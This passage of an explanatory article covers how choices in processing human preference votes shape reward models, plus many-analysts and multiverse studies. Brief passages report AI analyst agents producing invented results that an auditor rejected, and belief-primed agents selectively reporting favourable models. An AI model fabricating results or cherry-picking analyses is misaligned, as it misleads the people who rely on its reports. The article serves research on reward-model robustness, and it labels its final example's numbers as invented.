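# Analyst degrees of freedom in turning human preference data into reward models

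## From human comparisons to a reward model: the steps and the choices

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models using people's judgments of the models' answers. Developers use it where no automatic check can tell a good answer from a bad one, as with stories or advice. Raters read two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. Engineers then use these records to train a second model, called a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score, higher for the kind of answer that raters preferred. These scores replace the raters' judgments during the rest of training, when the language model produces far more answers than people could read.

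Researchers rarely train a reward model on the raters' records, known as preference data, without first making several decisions. They decide which raters to leave out, what to do when raters disagree or see no difference, how much each vote counts and which pretrained model to start from. These are analyst degrees of freedom, meaning decisions in processing or modelling data for which more than one option is defensible. Each decision, together with its options, is a fork, and a complete path through the forks, from raw data to result, is a specification. Anyone who relies on a reward model has reason to ask how much a different specification would have changed its scores, and whether published alignment results would still hold.

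### From the rater's screen to a training label

Few organisations publish enough for an outsider to follow a comparison from the rater to the reward model. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, knows of no open model released with both its full human preference data and the methods behind them. The largest recent human datasets are in NVIDIA's HelpSteer series, and one of them is well documented. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 raters. Three to five people rated each pair of responses on a whole-number scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale had no zero, so a rater who saw no difference still had to favour one response. Raters could also mark both responses as invalid, which the dataset records as −100.

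The team then removed any pair that received even one "neither is valid" vote. For every other pair, it kept the three votes closest to one another and discarded the pair if those three lay more than two points apart. It averaged the three votes and rounded to the nearest whole number. Some averages rounded to zero, meaning a tie, although the scale had not let annotators choose one. The team included these pairs in the public release but did not use them for training.

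Suppose five raters give a pair the votes 2, 1, 1, −1 and −3. Four analysts could handle these votes differently without any of them making an error. The first follows the rules above, drops the last two votes, averages the other three to get 1.33, and labels the pair "second response slightly better". The second averages all five votes, gets zero, and drops the pair. The third keeps each vote as its own training example, with three favoring the second response and two favoring the first. The fourth accepts only unanimous pairs, so this one is excluded.

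With votes of −1, −1 and 1, two of the three raters preferred the first response, but the average rounds to zero and the pair is dropped. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), on an earlier dataset in the series, justifies this on the grounds that an average near zero signals low confidence and may add noise. Dropping these pairs makes sense if votes split because raters were careless or the choice was close, but less sense if raters wanted different things. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined MultiPref, a dataset with four ratings per pair, and found that raters disagreed over which response was better in about 39% of pairs, even after setting aside those where everyone had at most a slight preference.

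Annotations can also be excluded based on who made them. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), the vendor that supplied the raters removed annotations from those it considered "untrusted" and from those who consistently disagreed with the others. Together with other filters, this discarded about half of all annotations. A rater who keeps disagreeing may be inattentive or may hold a considered minority view, and an analyst cannot tell which from the agreement rate alone.

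Some choices come before anyone votes. Early work at Anthropic used an eight-point scale with no tie option, while the public comparison site Arena allows ties. In *Lecture 8* of a companion course, Lambert calls the number of points and the tie option "design choices that change the data you collect". The choice of vendor may matter as well. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the three subsets from one vendor have most of their labels near −2 and 2, while the subset from a second vendor peaks at zero on the same scale. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first vendor may have trained its raters to give firmer verdicts. The second vendor's prompts may also have been easier, and the data don't show which explanation is right.

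### From label to score

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 in which the chance that response A beats response B depends only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The logistic function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1 and the probability that a rater prefers A is about 0.73. A difference of 2 gives 0.88, and equal scores give 0.5.

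To build the reward model, engineers take a pretrained language model, the base model, and attach a small layer that outputs one number. They then adjust the whole to reduce a loss, which for each pair is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the raters' choice. In the example, it is 0.31 if the label favours A and 1.31 if it favours B. Lowering the average loss over all pairs widens the gap between scores where similar pairs have consistent labels and narrows it where their labels conflict.

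Only differences between scores have meaning, because nothing else enters the formula. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 give the same 0.73 as any other pair one point apart. The added constant can even vary from prompt to prompt (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*), so a 3 on one prompt and a 1 on another do not show that the first answer was better. Raw scores from two reward models are not directly comparable for the same reason. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that ten scoring layers, trained independently on the same data and on top of the same frozen base model, differed by more than a constant shift. Some real disagreement therefore remains even when every fork is held fixed, and a study of forks has to show an effect larger than that.

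Analysts also choose whether and how the loss accounts for the strength of raters' preferences. The formula ignores it, and most teams don't change that. According to Lambert, Meta's Llama 2 team added a margin that required a wider gap between the two responses' scores when the preference was stronger, then removed it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. Wang and colleagues instead scaled the loss by the strength of the preference.

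The analyst must also choose how to weight the comparisons. For InstructGPT, a 2022 model, OpenAI's raters ranked between four and nine answers per prompt. Nine answers yield 36 pairs and four yield six, so the team averaged the loss within each prompt to stop the longer lists from dominating. Similarly, a rater who judged 1,000 pairs has a hundred times the influence of one who judged ten, unless the analyst weights their judgments differently.

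### How the score trains a policy, and how DPO does without it

The language model in training, called the policy, writes answers to a set of prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm maximises the average score minus a penalty, β × KL, where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the policy could drift towards answers unlike any that raters saw, where the scores are least reliable. Best-of-n sampling uses the same scores without reinforcement learning. The model writes n answers, and the system returns the one with the highest score.

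Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same pairs with no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the fact that the policy which maximises the penalised score has a known formula. Turned around, that formula expresses the score of an answer through the policy itself:

r(answer) = β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model) + a term that depends only on the prompt

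The last term cancels because Bradley–Terry uses only differences. The remaining terms go into the loss above, and training then raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. Every decision about raters, ties and votes carries over unchanged. The choice of base model becomes the choice of which model to tune. Evidence about forks comes from both routes, but standard DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, while reinforcement learning keeps generating new answers that no rater has judged.

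### The forks

| Step | Decision | Defensible options |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | May raters declare a tie? | Five-point scale with a tie; six- or eight-point scale without one |
| Rater exclusion | Whose judgments enter at all? | Everyone's; only those of raters who pass quality checks; only those of raters who usually agree with others |
| Item exclusion | Which pairs are too contested? | None; pairs with widely spread votes; all pairs without a unanimous vote |
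| Tie rule | What happens to "no preference"? | Drop it; count half a win for each side; model a tie as a third outcome |
| Aggregation rule | How do several votes become a label? | Majority; average of all; average of the closest three; one training example per vote |
| Rater weighting | How much does each rater count? | Equal weight per judgment; equal weight per rater; more weight for raters estimated to be reliable |
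| Preference strength | Does "much better" count for more? | No; through a margin; through a scaled loss |
| Base model | Where does training start? | Any of several pretrained models of similar size and quality |
| Evaluation | What counts as a good reward model? | Agreement with held-out labels; a public benchmark; the behaviour of a policy trained on it |

Nine choices with three options each would give 19,683 specifications, though some options can't be combined. Running all the defensible specifications on the same data is called multiverse analysis.

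An option belongs in the table only if an informed analyst who knew everything about the data could argue for it. This rules out mistakes such as averaging the code −100 with the ordinary votes, swapping the chosen and rejected answers, or letting test pairs into the training set, because we can't learn anything about legitimate disagreement from their effects.

In routine tuning, the labels stay fixed, so a team can try several learning rates and keep the one with the best accuracy on held-out labels. A team can't use accuracy to choose a tie rule or an exclusion rule, because those rules change the labels. An analyst who drops contested pairs from both the training set and the test set will probably see accuracy rise with no improvement in the model. Filtering can also raise agreement between raters. Wang and colleagues report agreement of 0.89, where 1 is perfect, and credit it partly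 to filtering out outlying votes and contested pairs. Some choices are hard to separate from routine tuning. A team can compare base models on fixed labels and keep the most accurate, but the choice is still a fork if the runners-up are nearly as accurate and score other texts differently.

### What it means for a reward model to have learned values

"Learned values" here means whatever a reward model systematically scores higher, or a policy trained on the same preferences systematically does more often, according to a stated test. Researchers use three kinds of test, which can give conflicting results.

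The most common test of a reward model is accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the answer that the label favours. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines accuracy as how often the model ranks two answers in the same order as a "ground truth" reward. In practice, human labels are usually used in place of the ground truth, so measured accuracy also depends on the analyst choices that produced those labels.

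A second test is to have the reward model rank texts that plainly express values. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) did this with single words and found that reward models built on Meta's Llama leaned towards words of agency, while those built on Google's Gemma leaned towards words of communion. The remaining test is to train a policy and observe what it does.

Two reward models can have the same accuracy and still differ in other ways. Accuracy measures how many pairs a model gets wrong, not which ones, so two models with 70% accuracy may fail on different kinds of answer. It also ignores the size of the gaps between scores, which reinforcement learning uses. Finally, it covers only the answers in the test set, and a policy may move towards answers outside that set during training.

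In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then trained five reward models from each. For a given task and model size, the 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points on summaries. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time. The models were small by present standards, with at most 3 billion parameters, but the disagreement did not go away as size increased within that range.

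In the more recent HelpSteer3 project, Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on their English-language subsets and another on the multilingual subset. When the correct and incorrect answers were both short, the two models favoured the correct one almost equally often (84.6% and 84.7%). When the incorrect answer was long, the English model's figure fell to 59.8% and the multilingual model's only to 78.3%. The multilingual model also scored higher on the benchmark RM-Bench (82.4% to 79.9%) but lower on JudgeBench (69.4% to 73.7%).

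The two policies then ranked in the opposite order to their reward models on RM-Bench. The policy trained with the English model scored 87.0 on Arena Hard, a test of difficult user requests, and the other scored 69.8. Part of that gap may reflect a shared bias toward long answers, since a language model judges Arena Hard. The two policies also trained on different prompts. The case shows how far the measures can diverge, but it does not isolate the effect of any single choice.

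Later papers reach similar conclusions. *RewardBench 2* (2025) treats benchmark accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF, and recommends reusing a top-ranked reward model's recipe instead of the model itself. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some ranking errors are harmless to a policy while others are very harmful. Its measures weight errors by harm and usually predicted policy performance better than plain accuracy did, though sometimes still weakly.

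### Why the choices matter when nobody is fishing

The idea behind analyst degrees of freedom comes from psychology. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) coined the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the many decisions researchers make while collecting and analysing data, such as whether to gather more, which observations to exclude and which measures to combine. In about 30 articles, they found cut-offs for a "too slow" reaction time that ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds, none of them necessarily incorrect. They then simulated data with no effect and found that a researcher free to exploit four common kinds of flexibility could get a statistically significant result 61% of the time, against a nominal 5%. They blamed ambiguity about the right choice and the wish for a positive finding rather than malice.

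In that simulation, the researcher still tries several analyses and reports one that worked. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, showed that the same problem can arise when the researcher runs only one. The researcher may choose that analysis for good reasons after seeing the data, but would have chosen another for equally good reasons had the data looked different. The reported error rate is calculated as if the procedure had been fixed in advance.

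The same thing can happen with preference data, even when only one reward model is trained and no one is looking for a flattering result. For example, an engineer might open a new batch of labels, notice that one vendor's raters hedge a lot, and drop the near-ties. If the raters had been firmer, the engineer would have kept the near-ties.

Deciding everything beforehand would remove that dependence on the data, but another equally reasonable plan, also fixed in advance, might still have produced a different reward model. Gelman and Loken note that multiplicity does less damage when samples are large and measurement is precise, and preference datasets are often large. But more labels will not settle a choice between options with different estimands (the exact quantities that analyses are meant to estimate). For example, dropping ties estimates how often A wins among raters who have a preference,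 while counting each tie as half a win estimates a different quantity.

Two recent papers extend the argument to AI research. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) adds the choice of model to the list of freedoms and notes that such choices multiply. *Position* (2026), which is about scientific datasets in general, argues that the main problem is what people share. A released dataset usually comes from one pipeline, so even careful users cannot examine the other defensible versions. For preference data, the remedy would be to release every vote along with the final label.

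## Experiments that give many analysts the same data

Researchers can test how much a result depends on the analyst by giving many analysts the same data and question, having them work independently, and comparing their answers. In this design, called a many-analysts study, the analysts identify the possible choices themselves, so nobody has to list them beforehand. The experiments described here come from the social sciences, neuroscience and finance. None of them used preference data, but they are the most direct evidence of how far competent analysts diverge when nobody tells them which methods to use.

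### What the human teams found

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same data on 2,053 soccer players and 3,147 referees, and asked whether referees give more red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The organisers expressed each team's result as an odds ratio, the odds of a red card for the darkest-skinned players divided by the odds for the lightest-skinned, so 1 means no difference. The estimates ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant effect.

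The teams chose different statistical models and adjusted for 21 combinations of facts about the players. Some adjusted for a player's club or league, but the data gave only his current club, not the one he played for when he got the card. One team leader suspected that this adjustment explained why some teams found no effect. The organisers asked the teams concerned to rerun their models without it, then let them decide which version to keep. All the teams had already reviewed one another's methods and had a chance to revise their own. Expertise, prior beliefs and peer ratings of quality did not account for the remaining spread.

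The full range exaggerates the disagreement among analysts. The two highest estimates, 2.88 (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 11.47) and 2.93 (0.11 to 78.66), were very imprecise. The next highest was 1.71.

In another experiment, described in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams the same cross-country survey data and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The results ranged from large negative effects to large positive ones. The organisers recorded every step of each team's work and expected the teams' choices to explain much of this variation, but those choices explained very little of it.

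The closest parallel to processing preference data comes from brain imaging. Seventy teams tested nine hypotheses on one set of scans, and no two teams prepared the scans the same way, according to *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes*, a review of reforms in science. Those differences affected both the results and the conclusions. Analysts of preference data also make most of their choices while preparing the data, before anyone fits a model.

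The organisers of such experiments may have picked questions on which analysts were bound to disagree. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) avoided this by using a stratified random sample of 100 published studies. At least five analysts retested one claim from each study. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. Effect sizes matched the original less often, with only 34% of the new estimates within 0.05 standard deviations of it and 57% within 0.20.

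All the analysts upheld the original claim in 34 of the 100 studies. They did so for nearly half of the experiments but less than a third of the observational studies, perhaps because an experiment leaves analysts fewer choices. The 74% figure could be too high or too low. The analysts could read the original paper, which may have drawn them towards its method, but some may have wanted to report something new.

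### Standard and nonstandard errors

A standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary if someone drew a new sample and repeated the same analysis. Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues, in *Nonstandard Errors*, introduced a matching term for the variation that comes from the analysts. A nonstandard error is the spread of estimates among researchers who test the same hypothesis on the same data. If θ(D, A) is the estimate that analysis A produces from data D, then

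standard error = spread of θ(D, A) over new samples D, with A fixed

nonstandard error = spread of θ(D, A) over analysts' choices A, with D fixed

When 164 teams tested six hypotheses about financial markets on one sample, the nonstandard errors, which measure how much estimates vary between teams, were about as large as the standard errors. By a rough calculation, the soccer estimates also varied about as much between teams as they would have between samples. The middle half of the 29 estimates runs from 1.21 to 1.39, a width of 0.18. One team with the median estimate of 1.31 reported a 95% interval of 1.09 to 1.57, which implies a standard error of about 0.12. With that standard error, the middle half of estimates from repeated samples would be about 0.17 wide.

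Larger samples reduce standard errors but do not necessarily reduce nonstandard errors. Aczel and colleagues found that reanalyses that matched the original estimate had similar sample sizes to those that did not.

The journal version of *Nonstandard Errors* (2024) reports that the spread in results across analysts was smaller for more reproducible and more highly rated work, and that rounds of peer review reduced it. The participants also underestimated the spread, so an analyst's confidence that others would get the same answer is weak evidence that they would.

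### Did the teams answer the same question?

The main objection to these experiments is that the teams often answered different questions, and an adjustment that is right for one question can be wrong for another. Two sociologists who reanalysed the soccer data in 2021 found that teams had interpreted the task in at least four ways. Some teams measured the gap in red cards between dark- and light-skinned players, which needs no adjustments. Most looked for racial bias, which requires comparing players who are alike in other ways, such as position. A few searched for whatever best predicted red cards, and others deliberately tried unusual methods because they knew many other teams had the same data.

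The two sociologists then settled on the question of racial bias and ran 486 regressions, covering every combination of adjustments they considered reasonable. The median odds ratio was 1.28, close to the teams' 1.31, but the standard deviation was only 0.06, compared with 0.45 across the teams. This gap is partly due to the teams' two imprecise estimates near 2.9, but without them the teams' standard deviation is still about 0.18, three times as large. The results remained as divided on statistical significance as before, with 68% of the regressions significant, compared with 69% of the teams' results. The sociologists also warned that consistent results can still be wrong. The data did not record how many minutes each player spent on the pitch, and a modest difference in playing time could account for the whole effect.

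In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, Engzell (2023) raises the same objection to the immigration experiment. Its data contained two measures of immigration and six of support for social policy, on subjects from pensions to housing, so the teams were testing several hypotheses as if they were one. Much of the variation was also within individual teams' results, and most estimates were close to zero. In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) agree that hypotheses should be clearer, but say they deliberately copied a common situation, in which researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suited to testing it.

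That is a fair defence, because readers of a single published result seldom know which version of the question the analyst had in mind. But it leaves open how much analysts would still disagree if they all aimed at the same estimand. Testing this with people takes a lot of labour. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) puts the finance experiment at roughly 27 person-years. Several groups have therefore turned to AI agents that write and run their own analyses.

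### Replacing the teams with AI agents

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran AI agents almost 5,000 times on three datasets, including the soccer data. They told each agent which quantity to estimate and let it decide the rest. A separate AI auditor rejected a third of the runs for faults such as invented results. Estimates from the remaining runs still differed, and on a question about television news and political views they ranged from negative to positive.

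This result weakens the objection but does not refute it, because the instructions did not fully specify the estimand. For the soccer data, they called for an "adjusted" difference in risk without specifying what to adjust for, and the human teams had differed on that choice. In a further test, Bertran and colleagues gave the agents the documented method of one human soccer team, and the agents' estimates clustered around that team's. At least in that case, full instructions evidently removed much of the spread.

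The same experiment showed that prompts can steer the results. Telling agents that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible had a modest effect, but telling them to look for supporting results had a much larger one. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the most confirmation-seeking prompt than with the most sceptical one, depending on the dataset. The audit reduced this gap but did not eliminate it.

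In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), Miao, Pritchard and Zou found that belief alone had a clear effect. Each of their agents received a short paragraph stating a belief, such as being for or against immigration, and an instruction to analyse the data rigorously. It then fitted ten models in each of ten rounds and chose one of the hundred to report. On the immigration question, the two camps' average estimates differed by 0.020, or 72% of the gap between human teams with opposing views. The camps' results were nearly the same in the first round and diverged as the agents tried more models. Belief may have mattered more here than in the earlier experiment because each agent could see a hundred results before choosing one.

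A smaller gap appeared even when the experimenters scrambled the data to remove any real effect. Similar gaps remained when they fixed the target quantity in advance, which answers the "different questions" objection more directly. Reviewers could not settle which camp was right. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the reports. Human experts checked 40 reports, and a majority passed 31 of them, though the experts agreed only weakly with one another.

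Miao and colleagues also kept the models that the agents tried but did not report. On the immigration question, 4,392 of these analyses passed review, and the central 95% of their estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis. The most influential choice was how to measure immigration. Analyses that used the number of immigrants living in a country tended to produce negative estimates, while those that used new arrivals tended to produce positive ones. This supports Engzell's point, since the two measures arguably test different hypotheses.

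They used this collection to judge how unusual a reported result is. Their m-value is the probability that an acceptable analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. If human teams had reported typical analyses, 5% of their results would have had m-values below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Miao and colleagues take this as a sign of selective reporting. However, the agents may have tried a narrower range of methods than people do, which would make ordinary human analyses look extreme.

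Some evidence for that second explanation comes from a pilot that Gao and Xiao ran before auditing ten published papers by another method. They modelled it on the finance experiment and gave 150 agents, all built on Anthropic's Claude models, six hypotheses about trading in one large investment fund from 2015 to 2024. Every agent fitted a trend line, and none used relative changes, the method 58% of the human teams had chosen. However, the wording of the instructions may have favoured a trend.

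Within that narrower range the agents still disagreed, and for some hypotheses nearly all the disagreement came from one fork:

| Quantity whose yearly trend the agents estimated | Width of the middle half of estimates (% a year) | Most influential fork | Share of variance it explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | 2.43 | Absolute or signed values | 17% |
| Quoted spread (gap between buying and selling prices) | 0.43 | Logarithm or raw level | 88% |
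| Realised spread (a trading cost) | 5.28 | How to weight trades | 14% |
| Trading volume | 10.69 | Dollars or number of shares | 95% |
| Volatility | 0.54 | Logarithm or raw level | 21% |
| Price impact (how far trades move the price) | 10.34 | Which measure to use | 62% |

Agents that measured volume in dollars found it rising by about 6% a year, while those that measured it in shares found it falling by nearly 5%. Both can be correct, because the fund's price rose over the decade. The 95% figure therefore also reflects analysts measuring different things. Market efficiency is a better example of disagreement over method. Among agents that used the same kind of measure, taking absolute instead of signed values changed the median trend from −0.6% to +1.6% a year.

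Written reviews from other AI agents barely changed the spread. Many agents revised their analyses (42% switched to a different measure), but they moved away from the middle at least as often as towards it. After the agents saw the five top-rated reports, the spread fell by 80% to 99% among agents that settled on the same kind of measure. Gao and Xiao attribute this to imitation. For trading volume, 87% of the agents that had counted dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars, with no analytical reason for either move.

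The human finance teams converged over their rounds of review. The pilot copied that experiment's stages, including one in which the teams saw the top-rated reports, so some of their convergence may also have been imitation.

### What carries over to preference data

The "different questions" objection applies strongly to preference data. Raters pick the "better" response, and the analyst has to decide whether to estimate the majority's choice, the average strength of preference or the view of the most careful raters. Teams that wrote down their target first would settle some later choices. For example, if the target is the share of all raters who prefer A, an analyst can no longer drop votes simply because they are outliers. Other choices would remain open, since deciding whose preferences count does not determine which base model to start from.

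The pilot also suggests that forks will differ greatly in importance, and that the most important one will depend on what is being measured. A rule for handling ties could affect how a reward model scores refusals without changing how much it favors long answers. If most developers handle ties in the same way, that is only weak evidence that the method is right, because they may have compared the alternatives or may have just copied a well-known recipe.

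A many-analysts study of reward models would be harder to score than the soccer experiment, where each team's answer was a single number. A reward model can score any answer to any prompt, and different models' scores have no common zero point. To compare two teams' models, the organisers would have to choose a set of prompts and answers, then count how often the models rank a pair of answers in opposite orders. Two models might rank almost all coding answers the same way but differ on political ones, so the nonstandard error would depend on the prompts and answers chosen. The organisers could come closer to the soccer experiment by asking about one property, such as how often the model scores a flattering answer above an honest correction.

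Each team would also have to train several reward models with different random seeds, since retraining changes the scores even when every analytic choice stays the same. The organisers could then compare the variation between teams with the variation within each team.

Preference data may have no single correct ranking to recover, because raters can want different things. In the soccer data, whether referees treat players alike is a matter of fact, even though nobody knows the true value. Organisers could create a known answer for preference data by simulating raters who follow a chosen scoring rule, but this would only show which methods work when people behave like the simulation. With real raters, some of the spread between teams' results would reflect different decisions about whose preferences to follow.

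AI agents would make such a study more affordable. The 150-agent pilot cost $1,558, although training the reward models would cost extra. Using agents from a single developer could understate how much analysts disagree. When Gao and Xiao repeated the first stage with 35 OpenAI agents, 34 of them measured volume in shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents, and the spread on that question fell from 10.7% to 1.7% a year. A study of reward models would need agents from several developers, and some human teams to find decision points that the agents miss.

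## Multiverse analysis, and how to run one on a reward model

In a multiverse analysis, a single team lists the forks and runs every defensible specification. This takes less labour than a many-analysts study because nobody repeats another's analysis, and it covers combinations no analyst would have picked. The drawback is that the results don't reflect any fork the team leaves off the list.

### How the method works

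*What's a multiverse good for anyway?* (Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman) traces multiverse analysis, under that name, to 2016, when Gelman and others reanalysed a study of women's fertility, religiosity and politics. The study had reported that on the fertile days of their cycle, single women were less religious and women in relationships were more religious. The reanalysis varied five decisions, such as which days count as fertile and whether to exclude women with irregular cycles. For the first of the study's two samples, the options made 180 combinations, but 60 of these combined incompatible options. Of the remaining 120, only seven gave a statistically significant result.

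One fork came from a badly worded question, and a clearer question would have removed it. An analyst could count women who chose "dating or involved with only one partner" as single, count them as in a relationship, or leave them out. The "no preference" button in a rating tool has a similar flaw if raters press it both when two answers are equally good and when they cannot judge them.

*Multicurious*, a guide for several disciplines by Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026), divides current practice into five steps: define the focus, define the set of specifications, compute them, plot the results and interpret them. Defining the focus means choosing which result to track and which stages of the work to vary. The analysts then collect options from published studies, expert panels or a many-analysts exercise. They have to screen whole specifications as well as single options, because two sensible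 choices may not fit together. For example, a strict rule for removing outliers may leave too little data for a complex model. Short and colleagues recommend giving a reason for every rejected combination and registering the list before running anything. Otherwise a team could leave out the specifications that gave unwelcome results.

In their 2020 work on specification curves, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson screened specifications by requiring each to be theoretically justified, statistically valid and not redundant. Gao and Xiao later turned these conditions into a scoring rubric. The last condition matters because near-duplicates make a result look more robust than it is.

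A specification curve shows the results in order of size, with a column of marks under each result showing the choices that produced it. If nearly all the lowest results have the same mark, the option it represents is probably lowering them.

Counting the significant results does not test the whole set, because all the specifications use the same data and their errors tend to be correlated. Simonsohn and colleagues proposed a test that compares the whole curve with the curves that would arise if there were no effect. In an experiment, the analyst can shuffle the records of who received the treatment, rerun every specification on the shuffled data and note the median estimate. After many repetitions, the p-value is the share of shuffles whose median is at least as far from zero as the median from the real data. A small p-value is evidence against "no effect in any specification", but it does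 not show that the effect holds in all of them.

Readers of the curve can also mistake the share of specifications that support a conclusion for the probability that the conclusion is true. Rohrer and colleagues discuss this "illusion of probability". The share depends on how many options the analyst listed at each fork, so 80% support does not mean the conclusion is 80% likely to be true. An analyst who replaces one age limit with four similar ones quadruples the number of specifications with an age limit without adding any evidence.

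### What multiverses have found

*Meta-Analyzing the Multiverse* (Olsson-Collentine, van Aert and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest set of results from psychology. It used data from ten projects in which many laboratories had repeated the same experiment. Counting each outcome in each laboratory separately gave 294 studies, typically with thousands of specifications each. In 70% of the studies, no specification gave a significant result in the predicted direction, which is fairly reassuring. But most of the projects had found no significant effect on average, and if there is no effect, a single planned analysis should give such a result about 2.5% of the time. A researcher free to search all the specifications could have found one in the other 30% of the studies.

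For most outcomes, the median standard deviation across a study's specifications was 0.11, in units of the standard deviation between people. A typical study had about 85 participants, which implies a standard error of roughly 0.22, so analysis choices added about half as much uncertainty as sampling did. The many-analysts experiments found that analysis choices added more uncertainty relative to sampling. One likely reason is that Olsson-Collentine and colleagues varied only exclusions and scale scoring, which they did not expect to change the effect under study.

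The same fork also varied in importance between laboratories. One of the projects tested whether a demanding task impairs performance on the next task. In one laboratory, the most influential fork was how accurate participants had to be to stay in the data. In another laboratory using the same protocol, it was how to define outliers. The samples were small, so chance probably explains much of the difference, and large preference datasets may give steadier rankings. Still, a team that finds tie rules unimportant in one preference dataset should check a second before telling others to ignore them.

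A much less reassuring result comes from software engineering. In *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research*, Cassee and Feldt (2025) re-examined a study that Cassee co-wrote, which had found that after software projects adopted automated testing of code changes, reviewers discussed the changes less but asked for about as many revisions. Cassee and Feldt varied nine decisions and ran 3,072 specifications, of which only six reproduced the published results.

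In about a third of the specifications, at least one statistical model could not be fitted, so no researcher could have published them. The standard for success was also strict, since a specification had to match the original direction and significance of three quantities for each of four outcomes. Roughly 20% of specifications matched for each of the two outcomes about discussion. All six successes divided time into 45-day periods, whereas the published study had used 30-day ones. The original settings were therefore either missing from the grid or did not reproduce the original results, and we cannot separate that problem from sensitivity to the forks using the number of successes alone.

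The ranking of the forks is more informative. Changing only the length of the time periods altered the overall outcome in 86.3% of cases. Even changing the number of digits kept when rounding, which few researchers would think of as a decision, altered it in 2%.

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024), in *One Model Many Scores*, brought the method to research on algorithmic fairness. Their example was a model that predicts from US census data whether someone has public health insurance. Nine design decisions, such as whether to include race as a predictor and how to group ages, gave 61,440 specifications. For each one, they measured how unequal the model's error rates were across racial groups. They then held the model fixed and varied only the evaluation, for instance by testing it on one city or leaving out non-citizens. The same model could get very different fairness scores, so a developer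 could make a discriminatory model look fair without changing it. A developer could likewise make a reward model look better by choosing which held-out comparisons to test it on.

Gao and Xiao used AI agents to audit ten published papers in information systems, finance and economics. One agent first reproduced the published estimates, which guards against the problem in the software study. A second listed possible forks, and a third applied the rubric and chose the significance test before anyone had seen a result. The third agent rated 952 of the 1,857 options valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. Other agents then ran the grid and checked the code. Gao and Xiao counted a conclusion as upheld if the estimate had the published sign and was significant under the chosen test.

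| Paper | Specifications | Same sign as published | Conclusion upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, first outcome | 96 | 99% | 78% |
| F, main analysis | 96 | 100% | 67% |
| J | 192 | 93% | 47% |
| A | 216 | 100% | 30% |
| F, secondary analysis | 74 | 68% | 20% |
| G | 110 | 95% | 17% |
| I | 168 | 64% | 10% |
| B | 243 | 72% | 9% |
| D, second outcome | 96 | 40% | 7% |
| C | 176 | 95% | 3% |
| E | 108 | 22% | 0% |
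| H | 180 | 77% | 0% |

The direction of an effect was usually much more robust than its significance. In Paper C, 95% of specifications produced an effect in the published direction but only 3% supported the conclusion, mainly because the agents used a stricter method for calculating standard errors. Paper E is a more serious case, since most specifications produced an effect in the opposite direction.

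A result that a high share of specifications support can still be unsound, because every specification in a grid can have the same flaw. In Paper J, 91 specifications supported the conclusion, but 90 of them also showed an "effect" before the event that was supposed to cause it.

The audit's results also depended on analytic choices. When Gao and Xiao repeated it with another company's model, six of the ten overall verdicts agreed. For Paper I, the second model's specifications omitted a control for existing trends that all of the first model's had included, and the share upholding the conclusion rose from 10% to 46%. The test of the whole curve was equally sensitive. For Paper A, it first gave p = 0.09, then p = 0.035 after a reviewing agent noticed that the comparison periods overlapped the real event. A third model rejected that kind of test.

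Many of the published papers barely discussed the choices that mattered most, so an outsider who listed only the choices a paper mentions would have missed those.

### An illustrative design with 216 specifications

The following design is illustrative, and its numerical results are invented. Suppose a team has a preference dataset with five votes on every pair of answers, an identifier for each rater and a "no preference" button. HelpSteer3-Preference would not work because its scale had no such option. The team wants to know how much its choices change the reward model's bias toward flattery.

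| Fork | Options |
|---|---|
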